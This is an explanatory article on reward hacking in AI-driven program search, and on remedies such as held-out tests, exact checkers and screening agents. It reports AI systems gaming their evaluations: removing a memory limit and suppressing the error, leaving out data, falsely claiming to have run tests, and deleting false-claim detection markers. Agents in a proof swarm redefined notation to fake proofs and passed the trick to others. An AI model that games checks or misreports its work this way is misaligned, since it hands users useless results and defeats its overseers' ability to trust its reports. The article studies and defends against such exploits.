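Kramár and colleagues say that surprising failures like this were common. They recommend starting with a small run, tracking measures that the search doesn't optimise, and repairing the evaluation before running a larger search. Late in their search, the best programs began to contain strange comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because a prompt asked the model for crazy ideas.

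### Computer systems research

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, used OpenEvolve to improve the algorithms that run databases, networks and cloud services. They consider such problems well suited to automated search because a simulator can measure performance with little computation. A language model sorted 420 records of their searches into nine kinds of failure, including overfitting to the test cases and exploiting the evaluation.

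Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, extended the work to ten tasks and three search systems. Several programs scored well without doing the job:

| Task | Exploit |
|---|---|
| Spread the parts of an AI model, called experts, evenly over processors | Gave 97% of the experts zero weight |
| Send data to several clouds at low cost | Left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90% |
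| Place AI models on processors with limited memory | Deleted the memory limit and suppressed the resulting error |
| Detect failures in a team of AI agents | Skipped a stage of the evaluation |

The researchers repaired the first evaluation by requiring at least one working copy of every expert. The second and third exploits arose when the language model could rewrite the whole file. When it could edit only a marked section, it could not change the memory limit. Cheng and colleagues report that full rewrites made exploits more frequent and harder to spot, but they support this with examples rather than counts. They recommend starting with restricted edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

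A typical search took a few hours and cost less than $30, so these researchers could afford to fix an evaluation and try again. They still had difficulty deciding what to reward. In the first task, they struggled to weigh how evenly the work was distributed against how long the algorithm took to distribute it.

### When outsiders or log files reveal the exploit

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolved faster low-level code for Nvidia's graphics processors. Outside users tested the published code and found that some of the reported speed-ups weren't real. Sakana AI then disclosed that the system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory. Running time is a good measure of such code only if the code still does the calculation, and the flaw let some programs avoid the check for correct results. The company said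 it would strengthen the evaluation and revise its claims.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. Its creators noticed that some agents claimed to have run tests when they hadn't, so they scored agents on avoiding such false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection code used to recognise a false claim. Its instructions told it to leave the markers alone, but it was still able to edit them. The researchers could trace this because they had kept a record of every change.

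### How well the remedies work

#### Held-out tests

Held-out tests, which are cases that the search never uses for selection, are good at exposing overfitting. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tasks, an algorithm had to run jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider could withdraw at any time. Algorithms evolved on a single pattern of availability did worse on new patterns, and a more varied set of training cases reduced the problem. In the main experiment on this task, the researchers reported final results on all the cases, including the 30% that the search had used.

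Detailed feedback can also encourage overfitting. In the same task, programs saved 7.7% when the language model was given only the average cost, 13.0% when it was also given the five worst cases, and 10.2% when it was given a full breakdown of every case.

A held-out test catches an exploit only if the exploit fails on that test. A program that saves money by leaving out data will do so on any dataset, so a held-out test will miss the exploit unless it also checks that all the data arrives. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of exploits in programming tasks, therefore combines held-out tests with language-model judges, checks for edited test files and human review. It found that the best automated method depends on whether the aim is to limit the harm from exploits or to find every one for study.

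#### Exact checkers

Exact checkers have the best record when designers can build them. When AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary parts of a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, the new circuit had to pass verification that it still performed the same function, so one that saved space by giving wrong answers would have failed. In the earlier comparison of three search systems, the two tasks with complete mathematical checks had no invalid winners.

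But the protection covers only the property the checker examines, and only if the candidate can't alter the checker. AlphaEvolve can't modify the user's evaluation function, yet the program with the redefined list still gave one a false length, because the function relied on the candidate's own code to report it. A safer evaluation would convert the output to a plain list of numbers before measuring anything.

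#### Review before the run

Bäuerle and colleagues' critique agent shows that a review can find familiar faults with little effort. It can't show how many exploits the review prevented, and participants still encountered many that the review missed. The reviewer sees the evaluation function but not the thousands of programs that the search will try against it, so a short trial search is a useful addition to a review.

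#### Screening candidates before they become parents

In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) tested a way to screen out exploits during the search. Their system, Vesper, uses a coding agent to write each new program and an evaluation function to score it. A second agent then reads the code and decides whether the program solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Vesper excludes flagged programs from the pool of parents, so later programs can't inherit their exploits.

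The task was again to pack 26 circles into a square, scored by their total radius. Each search had the same budget of 40 million tokens. The table shows averages or best results from two runs per setting, without access to records of past attempts:

| Model writing the programs | Screening | Programs | Flagged | Best score the system accepted | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | Above 10 billion | 2.63599 |
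| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |

Screening kept programs with absurd scores from winning, which spares users a useless result, but it didn't improve the best valid score. According to the paper's text, screening helped the larger model, but that model's best valid score was the same to five decimal places with and without screening. With the smaller model, there was nothing to screen out, and screening used tokens that could have gone toward generating more programs. The unscreened searches may have found good packings before exploits took over, or on islands that the exploits had not reached.

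A much simpler check would have caught the most extreme scores. Circles that don't overlap have a total area of at most 1 in a square of area 1, so the radii of 26 circles can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues similarly discarded every score above 3 after the unscreened runs. But a limit of this kind would miss an exploit that scored 2.7, which is still well above the best known packing.

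The comparison also supports the concern that stronger models exploit evaluations more. The reviewing agent flagged none of the smaller model's roughly 200 programs as exploits, whereas about 16 would be expected at the larger model's rate of 7.8%. However, the comparison covers only one task and two models, and the counts depend on the agent's judgement, which came from the smaller model in every setting.

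Circle packing produced no invalid winners in the earlier comparison, so the task alone can't explain these exploits. Vesper's agents can read and change files in their copy of the project, which includes the evaluation code. The paper doesn't attribute the exploits to this access, but a designer can keep such changes from affecting scores by evaluating each program with a separate, untouched copy of the code.

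### An exploit that spread by communication

Screening parents prevents exploits from spreading by inheritance, but agents that share information can also copy exploits from one another. In an experiment Google DeepMind reported in September 2026, 100 agents using Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The agents shared a public forum, private messages and a library of knowledge, according to Pixel Magazine's *Deepmind encheu uma sala com 100 agentes de IA* (2026). Under their instructions, proofs had to be genuine and any attempt to fool the checker would score zero.

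Le Fil IA's *Des agents IA dénoncent leurs collègues tricheurs* (2026) reports on a group of agents whose proofs went to a checker that tested whether the code compiled, not whether it proved the original statement. After the group had solved 37 problems properly, one agent found that it could redefine the notation in a problem to make the statement trivial to prove. Agents then used this exploit to "solve" the other 34 problems in 27 minutes, often with a single line of code. Even with a sound proof checker, the evaluation must therefore confirm that the candidate has proved the statement the designer wrote.

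The swarm had no selection between generations. In evolutionary search, an exploit spreads when the offspring of candidates that use it replace other candidates. In the swarm, an agent could adopt an exploit as soon as it read about it, and agents that didn't adopt it stayed in the group. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, writes that only 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter reported the cheating, some of them by using a bug-reporting tool to alert the human supervisors. Selection on the same scores would have favoured the agents that cheated and tended to remove those that reported them.

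Exploits can also pass between different models. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that agents built on small open models could induce stronger closed models to exploit evaluations, through shared code, memory and written plans. Systems that combined several candidates sometimes kept submissions that contained exploits.

Some evolutionary systems now have both routes. In Vesper, agents can inherit code from a parent and consult a database of past attempts. With the larger model, the reviewer flagged 16.6% of programs when agents had access to the database and 7.8% when they didn't, though with only two runs per setting, the difference could be due to chance. Vesper is designed to store only programs that pass the review, but any exploit the reviewer misses enters the database, where agents on every island can read it.
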